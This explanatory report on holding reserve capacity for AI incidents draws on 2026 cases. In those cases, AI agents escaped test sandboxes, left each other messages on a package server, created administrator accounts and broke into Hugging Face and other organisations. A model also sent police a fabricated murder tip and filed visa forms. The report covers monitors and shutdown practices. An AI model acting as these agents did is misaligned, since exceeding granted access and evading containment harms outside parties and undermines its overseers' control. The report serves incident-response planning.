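# Maintaining reserve response capacity for unforeseen AI incidents

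## What a response reserve is and who would hold one

A response reserve for AI incidents consists of the people, computing power, money, legal powers and fallback systems that an organisation keeps ready for failures whose cause it cannot know in advance. In July 2026 one AI company suddenly had to search about 141,000 records of its past tests for break-ins by its models that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that summer that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

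An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or an unauthorised effect. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. For example, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose one finds a working password for an outside company's server during a test. Logging in would be an incident, but if the test happened to end first, the event would be a near miss.

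Slack is capacity that an organisation leaves unused in normal times or can free quickly. A surge is a temporary rise in response capacity above its normal level. In the July search, reading 141,000 records at an assumed five minutes each would take 11,750 hours, or about six years of one person's work. An AI company that wanted the answer within a week would need nearly 300 full-time readers, or a lot of spare computing power so that AI models could do most of the reading. Either way, it would have to find that capacity, and an AI company's staff and chips are usually already in use.

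### Prevention, reports and plans

Preventive measures, such as a tighter sandbox (the isolated environment in which a developer tests a model), make incidents less likely. A response reserve is for incidents that still happen, and it includes engineers who can drop their work to reconstruct what a model did after it got out of the sandbox. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It says the capacity to investigate matters because an operator that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

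Reporting an incident notifies an authority but does not repair the damage. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for AI developers, distinguished reporting from response at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes reporting as coming after the event and usually running one way, from company to regulator. It describes response as containing and repairing the damage in real time, together with the affected parties. FMF warned against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". An association of developers has an interest in playing down mandates, but the warning is sound, because a regulator can receive a perfect report and still have nobody to send. Reporting also uses up some of the reserve, because somebody has to establish the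 facts before the deadline.

A written plan is closer to a reserve, and much cheaper. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to list the accounts and keys that their AI systems use, map the data flows, document how the systems fail, and draw up a decision tree for containment before an incident. In his view, the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring" and are no faster than the others. He is probably right, but an instruction in the tree to restore the last clean version is useless unless the organisation has kept that version, has machines to run it on and has someone on duty to restore it.

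### Unforeseen causes, familiar needs

Nobody can write a full list of the ways in which AI systems will go wrong. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works for US intelligence agencies, sorts the causes into unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned training data. It leaves both lists open at the end. The idea behind a reserve is that the list need not be complete. Whatever the cause, responders have to find out what happened, stop it, restore what they stopped, decide who may order all this, and pay for it. (Defence planners call this way of thinking capability-based planning.)

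AI incidents that have little in common technically can require similar responses. Suppose an attacker slips corrupted examples into one model's training data, and another company's chatbot encourages users' delusions. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation at the May workshop, class data poisoning as an attack on AI and the chatbot's behaviour as misuse or malfunction. Both developers have to work out which model versions and which users the fault affected. Both may have to withdraw the model and restore an earlier one, and both need someone with the authority to order this and a budget to cover it.

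The resemblance is weaker in the details. Tracing corrupted data takes engineers, and judging whether a conversation harmed someone takes clinicians, so a reserve of security engineers would cover only half of this example. Raunak and Cihon asked whether AI incidents differ from those that existing guidance covers, then proposed separate workstreams for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction, which suggests some doubt that one procedure fits both. The recurring needs are therefore a better argument for holding general-purpose resources (computing power, cash, an earlier version of the model) than for holding any particular kind of expert. This argument rests on examples, and a strange enough incident could contradict it.

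### The five parts

The parts of a reserve match those needs only roughly, since finding out what happened takes both people and machines:

- Computing power for urgent evaluation. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks in a readiness self-check what would happen if an organisation's AI provider refused to process the evidence in the middle of an incident. Could the organisation switch to capacity that it controls "without a procurement cycle"?
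- The ability to roll back, which means returning a model, a training run or a service to an earlier version. A developer might keep last month's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, ready to take over from the current one.
- Staff who can come at short notice. In its AI Action Plan of 2025 the US government gave NIST the task of working with industry on the technical capabilities of incident response teams. Its example, which Raunak and Cihon quote, was "fly-away kits", the equipment that a team takes with it to the site.
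- Legal powers. An example would be a standing authority for a government agency to obtain a developer's transcripts (the records of what a model read, wrote and did during each run) within hours.
- Money. A fund could pay for investigators at a hacked company before anyone has settled who is liable.

### Possible holders

The developer is the natural first holder of a reserve because it has the model, the old checkpoints and the transcripts. However, it can't use the chips it sets aside for emergencies to train models or serve customers, so it has a standing incentive to keep too small a reserve.

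A deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own service, usually cannot repair the model. It can keep a fallback ready, such as a second model or a manual procedure. It can also work out in advance what it can isolate "without breaking production", a question Saul raises.

Governments have powers that no company has, but emergency frameworks and protocols still need people and machines to carry them out. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. The concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still being developed when the paper appeared. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the US research institute RAND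 argued for emergency protocols for cases where human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

Several developers or countries could also fund a shared pool of equipment that would mostly sit idle if a single member owned it. This works best when members have emergencies at different times. In the summer of 2026, at least four large developers had incidents of the same kind within a few months, and a pool sized for one member's emergency might have run short. Someone also has to be in command. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian responder asks "who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency?" and suggests that AI governance could learn from how disaster agencies prepare their systems ahead of time.

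Discussions of readiness often leave out affected third parties, such as a company whose server an escaped agent breaks into. That company may have no contract with the developer and may be the last to hear of the incident, yet it has to investigate and clean up its own systems at once. SANS asks organisations whether their response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

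### The key practices of October 2026

The most relevant official guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote its ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

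"Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that US government documents have used for advanced AI since the autumn of 2026. Johnson calls it the government's "now-preferred term". The agencies define an SI agent as typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools, so the term does not imply that a system outthinks people. Some documents still use the older term. NIST's general web page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, has a picture description that mentions "different areas of AI". NIST also invited people to a workshop on "AI Incident Management" in May and published the findings in November under the heading "SI Incident Management".

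The agencies' central term is "SI control incident". In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions break rules (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures that the operator used to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

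This definition is narrower than "AI incident". If an attacker plants hidden instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so they do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes a person using a model to plan a crime. It does extend beyond computer security to agents that move physical machinery or make payments without authorisation, so a reserve made up only of network specialists would be poorly suited to handling control incidents.

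In its press release, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint definition does not require real-world impacts, and it covers incidents whether or not they affect anyone outside the organisation. The difference matters to anyone counting incidents to size a reserve. For example, an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test environment meets the joint definition, but a reader of the press release might well leave it out.

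The agencies divide the ten practices into five stages. The right-hand column below is an inference about which parts of a reserve each stage would draw on.

| Stage | Key practices | What they would draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Staff time for drills; the means to stop an agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Computing power; people who check the monitors |
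| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Staff, computing power and fallback systems |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Computing power for new tests; a clean checkpoint |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Staff; legal permission to share evidence |

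Much of the detail under "Prepare" is about prevention, such as limits on network access and on what an agent can reach. The agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points. Other measures they recommend are closer to a reserve, including mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, criteria and severity scores for incidents, drills, and a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them. Johnson reports that the guidance also covers "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline, and calls for executives, once they know the risks, to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

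The items on technical controls, severity criteria, drills and reporting channels do not specify a number of staff on call, an amount of computing power or a sum of money. The word "rapidly" has no time limit attached, and none of the ten titles refers to money. A developer with two people on call could satisfy the item on drills as well as one with two hundred. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work, so "enough capacity for a severe incident" can mean something different at each company.

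On 2 November 2026, NIST announced Internal Report 8621, its account of the May workshop, which brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. According to the announcement, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers gaps in preparedness and response. NIST lists future work that includes revising its general guidelines for cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. It also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, though a company hacked by an escaped agent may be none of these.

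## What the AI incidents of 2026 required of responders

NIST and its partner agencies do not specify how many people or machines a developer should keep ready, so the next best guide is what responders had to do in the incidents of 2026. Companies and agencies have published enough about five cases from the second half of the year to reconstruct the responses, at least in outline. In four of them, AI agents acted on outsiders' systems without permission. In the fifth, two AI companies discovered weaknesses in other people's cryptography, though nothing had failed.

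### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped their sandbox through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, then used leaked credentials and other flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face reacted quickly. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered its production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began to replace others as a precaution. The company also brought in forensic specialists,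 reported the break-in to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July.

They also had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions (17,613, by Dubach's count of the daily totals in Hugging Face's later timeline). At one minute per action, reading it would take one person nearly 300 hours, or about seven working weeks. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents. Commercial models refused the material, so it switched to a model on its own machines, and it estimates that the agents then did in hours what would usually take days.

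By 16 July, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion, repaired its systems and warned its users, though it still did not know whose agents were involved or which model was behind the attack. This is decent evidence that responders can do much of their work before anyone knows the cause, which is the idea behind a response reserve.

OpenAI's side of the story is longer and less flattering. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described a series of warnings:

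- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on the package server and reaching the internet against the rules. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that this improvised message board existed or see why communication between agents mattered.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop.
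- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked credentials and had a rebuilt server running by the early hours of 6 July.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. Six minutes after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again.

In June somebody was on call, answered the alert and investigated it, so a bigger rota would probably have changed nothing. The responders needed to know what the other team had seen in May, and they may also have needed a rule that left them no discretion. It partly excuses them that a test in which agents attack computers sets off alarms even when it is going to plan. The quick restart in July is harder to defend, because the responders had fixed the flaw they knew about but nobody had established that the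 agents could no longer get out.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any OpenAI data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity linked to OpenAI's own package server. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, took over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, and one agent solved its assigned task at 17:34.

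That night responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. The files they had preserved included Hugging Face credentials, so they asked Hugging Face to revoke them, but it had already revoked two. This is how OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Two response teams had to compare notes to make that connection, and spare computing power would not have done it for them. They might have made it sooner if they had compared notes on 17 July, since OpenAI's server name also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

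Stopping the rest took much longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July and halted training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down a little-used checkpoint that it had missed. Staff also began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. In its post of 21 July admitting responsibility, OpenAI (2026) accepted that tighter controls would slow its research. It later delayed some of its most advanced training runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

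OpenAI needed outside help despite its size. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, checked its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated why the models had behaved as they did. Breached.company reports that they worked on site and took no payment. A developer planning a reserve shouldn't count on free investigators, especially when several developers need them in the same month.

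Explaining the incident publicly was a separate task for responders. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted "far more details" three days after OpenAI's admission. A group of security chiefs published the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July without waiting for those details. When Hugging Face published its own 23-page account that week, OpenAI added seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its admission.

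OpenAI's list of repairs is a fair guide to what it lacked in July. OpenAI is writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It is building a tool that can halt one kind of test across the company, and another that ends a test automatically if the people it pages do not answer. It also says that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next, different incident, because OpenAI had by then studied this one for weeks and tuned monitors on it for its review.

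All three of OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came at a weekend, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. This could be chance, but a rota that covered only office hours would have missed all three alerts. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after the admission, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that same day, when the first suspicious transcripts turned up. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems because a testing partner's environment, which Anthropic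 and the partner believed to be sealed, had a live internet connection.

The search took one day, which is fast for its size, but the rest of the response went more slowly. Anthropic notified the testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations on Monday 27 July. Two of the organisations replied, and neither had noticed anything. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Somebody has to find the right person at a company that has never heard of the test and persuade them that the message isn't a scam, and AI models that read transcripts can't do much of that.

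In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that its AI-run search, though fast, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an independent review that METR was preparing, and discovered a fourth incident among them. The company had dated its earliest incidents to April, but this one was from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

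Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. A reserve sized for the 141,006 records in the first search would have been far too small to check for others.

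Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. This is why it had noticed nothing until July. The three incidents found that month involved six runs out of 141,006. If a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the runs and recognises every bad one, the chance of catching at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶. A 1% sample gives a chance of about 6%, and a 10% sample about 47%, though the real odds depend on how Anthropic picked its sample. Small samples will usually miss events this rare, and a developer has to read nearly all its transcripts to be confident of finding every such run.

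Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic on the delay. He led a first letter on 10 August, received a reply on 24 August and wrote again on 2 September. The second letter (Casar, 2026) complained that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. It added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested that the company's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic had called its review proactive, but given the dates, Casar's argument is stronger.

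His letter also shows what a developer must be able to produce at short notice. He asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the test environments' network logs, whether anyone had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and which rules govern when the company reports an incident to its leaders, the government and the victims. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later the company disclosed a fourth.

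Working out why the models had behaved this way took longer than finding out what they had done. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, with altered evidence, and examined the models' internal activity. Anthropic then withdrew its earlier judgement. It had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, which it attributed to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing early was still the right choice, because the victims needed the facts about the break-ins and could do without an explanation of the models' motives. But experts in model behaviour then have to keep investigating for weeks after the engineers have finished.

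Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual check at the end of August. During the pause it built an automatic monitor that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved risky tests into stronger sandboxes and wrote rules for outside testers. Anthropic was better placed than most to respond, because it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring and had rolled back three days of a training run in February over a different problem. Even so, it had to build some of the tools it needed during the pause.

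The outside review was also slow to start. Anthropic was in talks with METR on 30 July and had signed an agreement by 9 September, about six weeks later. The agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and it gave METR access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information. A contract agreed in advance might have saved part of the six weeks before signing.

An older case at the same company suggests that incidents can take longer to detect than to contain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. As in the test break-ins, the company acted quickly once it knew,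 so a larger emergency team would have shortened only the time between discovery and containment.

### The UK institute's own test

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its cybersecurity testing. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a practice network to break into and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

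This incident happened at an organisation that evaluates the safety of others' work, and the developer had to ask it for the facts. In a statement carried by CNN (2026), Anthropic said that it was working with the institute "to gather more details" while it ran its own investigation. It stressed that the test conditions were deliberately permissive and that it had seen no escape from a secure environment. OpenAI also responded, describing two unsanctioned actions as going outside the test environment. The tester and the two developers each had an interest in how the others described the event.

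The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in these tests. Anthropic's full assessment and an independent one appeared on 23 October, 80 days after the institute's report. Part of that wait may be due to a backlog, since Anthropic was already investigating its own incidents and in early September listed the institute's transcripts as future work. A team that can handle only one investigation at a time will fall behind when incidents overlap, as they did this summer.

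### Forms sent to the police and the State Department

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October were stranger and less serious. On the night of 18 July, one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting and sent it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police form had flagged the message as spam, so no detective followed it up, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable".

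Most of that delay was the time it took to detect the problem, but nine or ten days passed between discovery and notification. Anthropic said it told the department as soon as it finished its technical review. That is reasonable for a software flaw, but a detective could be acting on a false lead in a murder case, and a short, provisional warning on the first day would have taken very little effort.

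Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department after the practice environments meant for the exercise failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). They filed one in May and 19 in August, and the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The August applications came after Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests and begun to harden them. In late July Anthropic had searched for break-ins, and filling in a public form does not involve one.

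The response involved fewer engineers and more officials. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that some cases involved federal, state and local government websites, and that the company notified each agency and briefed the White House, which soon demanded immediate disclosure from all AI companies. It describes the real-world impact as minimal. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This measure is blunt but probably sensible when a company does not yet know what else to look for.

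### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was not an AI incident by the definition used here, since the models worked as intended and nobody has reported any harm. But the models turned out to be capable of something that few people had planned for.

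Almost nothing that had helped in July worked here, because rolling back a model does not undo a discovery, and another laboratory could make the same one. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own switch to newer, post-quantum encryption standards to the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that, after a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

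The responders were cryptographers who could check the mathematics and officials with the clearance to hear it. People at two competing companies also had to agree on what to publish. The summer's incidents had already raised the question of whether the research should continue, and it came up again. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency had asked for a pause, but the joint statement announced none. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because discoveries will not stay inside a few laboratories.

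### Which needs recurred

The table compares the four incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face have separate columns because OpenAI had to stop its own agents, while Hugging Face had to repel them. The last row is partly inferred from what each organisation built or changed afterwards.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Anthropic, July | UK AISI | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 11 days after agents regained internet access; 54 days after they first had it | About two days | About three months (April incident); about seven (January incident) | Seen in its own testing | 72 days (police tip) |
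| Time to containment | 5½ hours from alert to first runs stopped; 10 days to the last checkpoint | About two days after entry | Tests stopped on the first day of the search | Standard internet access ended later | Internet access off within 11 days of finding the tip |
| Records examined | Actions, reasoning and outputs of past runs | About 17,600 actions | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | 43 runs | Transcripts of tests and internal use |
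| Work halted | The test, the main model, some advanced training | Compromised machines | Cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training environments | Tests with internet access as standard | Internal evaluations on the live internet |
| Outside help | CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, lawyers | Forensic specialists | Irregular, METR | The developers | — |
| Parties notified | Hugging Face, software vendor, owners of other services | Law enforcement, users | Irregular and the affected organisations | The public | Police, government agencies, White House |
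| What they had to improvise | A way to halt one test everywhere | A model that would accept forensic work | A monitor that blocks escapes | An inquiry shared with developers | Tools to block unwanted forms and requests |

Every organisation had to review records of what agents had done, and for the developers the number of records kept growing. Every organisation also restricted or stopped something, and the pauses lasted much longer than the emergencies that caused them. A response therefore involves weeks of delayed research as well as a few nights of overtime. Each organisation also had to deal with people it did not know, whether at a software vendor, a small company unaware that it had a problem, or a police department.

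Repair work varied much more. OpenAI and Hugging Face rebuilt whole systems, while Anthropic had nothing of its own to rebuild in July because the damage was on other people's machines. The expertise needed also varied, from cloud security specialists to researchers who study models' reasoning and staff who can explain a fake murder tip to a detective. In December, responders also needed cryptographers. This supports holding general resources first and arranging access to a wide range of experts, since no single developer could sensibly employ most of them.

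Some incidents required a much faster response than others. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents were reading stored secrets within three hours of the alert, so responders needed to act within minutes. Anthropic's break-ins were months old when it found them, so the size of the search mattered more than its speed. A reserve for incidents like these would need a few people with the authority to stop agents at any hour, plus a much larger capacity for reading and analysis that could arrive over days. This division is an inference from a handful of cases, and nobody has tested it.

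### How far the cases can be trusted

The table contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments from the same testing partner, and Anthropic searched for them because of OpenAI's incident. Every incident in the table came from agents working on tasks that a developer or tester had set them, mostly in tests. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of incident, such as a medical chatbot that starts giving dangerous advice. The cryptography case came from outside this group and did not fit the pattern.

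Most of the timings come from the companies themselves. The Hugging Face incident is the best documented. The attacker, the victim, the vendor of the flawed software, and METR with Redwood Research each published an account, and Breached.company found that the four agree on the forensics. Other events became public only under pressure. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to press reports summarised by Bot Mutiny. Google says that the model stopped each time. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said that it showed the need for independent verification. He is right, because the published record probably understates both the number of incidents and the length of the delays.

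The harm was also mild. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, the visa office had processed none of the forms, and the false tip went to a spam folder. As a result, no company had to withdraw a model that millions of people were using, pay large compensation or work while its own services were down. These would be the most expensive parts of a serious incident, and the 2026 cases provide no measurements of them.

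Finally, most of the responders were rich. OpenAI could order a company-wide response and hire the best-known forensic firm, and Anthropic could use Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. Hugging Face is smaller, but it had capable engineers and its own hardware. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement asked whether a small firm without such hardware could analyse an attack like this at all. The two organisations that learned of a break-in from Anthropic were in the worst position. They had detected nothing, and there is still little information about what they had to do to clean up.

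## How much reserve to hold

Five cases from 2026 are too few to estimate how often each need will arise or how large it will be. However, planners can work out which capabilities to hold before deciding how much of each they need. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets governments identify these capabilities without first deciding which AI disaster is most likely.

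### Planning by capability

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which is a weakness when planning for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

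A capability-based planner starts with a wide range of scenarios and asks what the government would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues used four classes of scenario: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. Within each class, they picked three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the system is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The aim is to make the scenarios as different as possible, so that planners don't have to judge which is most likely.

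The team then listed 65 capabilities, each a function paired with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed model". For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government field it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores each measure's effectiveness and side effects from one to three. Governments can use the resulting grid in different ways. One might pick measures that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

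In this small pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of them in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of reading the grid. If that holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model led with 32%. The team treats the ranking as tentative, and readers have reason to do the same, because coordination is bound to help a little in almost any crisis.

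In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once, which is a more useful result for sizing a reserve. If each of the 12 works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 work together only 54% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 99% reliability from each. A government would therefore gain almost nothing by continuing to add to its strongest capability.

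Capability planning requires less forecasting than ranking threats does. Ranking threats means estimating, for example, the chance that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. A capability planner only has to assume that this has happened and work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need. People could agree on those answers even if their estimates of the chance differed a thousandfold.

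Choosing the scenarios still involves some guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, so a set dominated by one threat would skew the results. They cite the US government's 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. They also accept that their method ranks capabilities but doesn't determine quantities or when to invest. Planners have to borrow from other fields to set quantities. The formulas below come mostly from shops and hospitals, and applying them to AI incidents is an inference.

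### The newsvendor rule

A developer deciding how many analysts to keep on call has much the same problem as a newsvendor deciding in the morning how many papers to buy. The newsvendor loses money on every unsold paper and on every customer who leaves without one.

Let *b* be the cost of being one unit short and *h* the cost of one idle unit. Let *F* be the probability that the current reserve is large enough. One more unit saves *b* if the reserve would have run short, which has probability 1 − *F*. Otherwise it wastes *h*. It is worth adding as long as *b*(1 − *F*) is greater than *hF*, so the best reserve is the one at which

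*F* = *b* / (*b* + *h*).

Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, call this fraction the critical ratio. If a missing unit costs nine times as much as an idle one, the ratio is 9/10, and the holder should cover demand 90% of the time. At that ratio, if a developer's emergencies need 20 analysts on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the developer should hold about 33 analysts, of whom about 13 would be idle in a typical emergency.

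Idle cost is fairly easy to measure. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (2026) points out that cloud providers may charge for unused reserved capacity, so the idle cost of computing power can appear on a bill. The holder can also reduce idle cost. If the analysts spend quiet weeks checking sandboxes, work they can drop at any moment, an idle analyst might cost half as much. The critical ratio then rises to about 95%, and the developer should hold 36.

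Shortage cost is much harder. No one has agreed what it costs to be one analyst short while agents are loose in another company's servers, and the answer depends on whose losses count. A developer that counts only its own might put the ratio of shortage cost to idle cost at 4 to 1 and hold 28 analysts. If it included the losses of the company its agents had hacked, the ratio might be 19 to 1, and it would hold 36. (These ratios are made up, but the direction of the error isn't.)

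The rule can also be used in reverse to judge someone else's reserve. In this example, a developer that keeps 20 analysts has enough for half of its emergencies. It is therefore acting as if being one analyst short were no worse than having one idle, and a board or regulator could ask whether it believes that.

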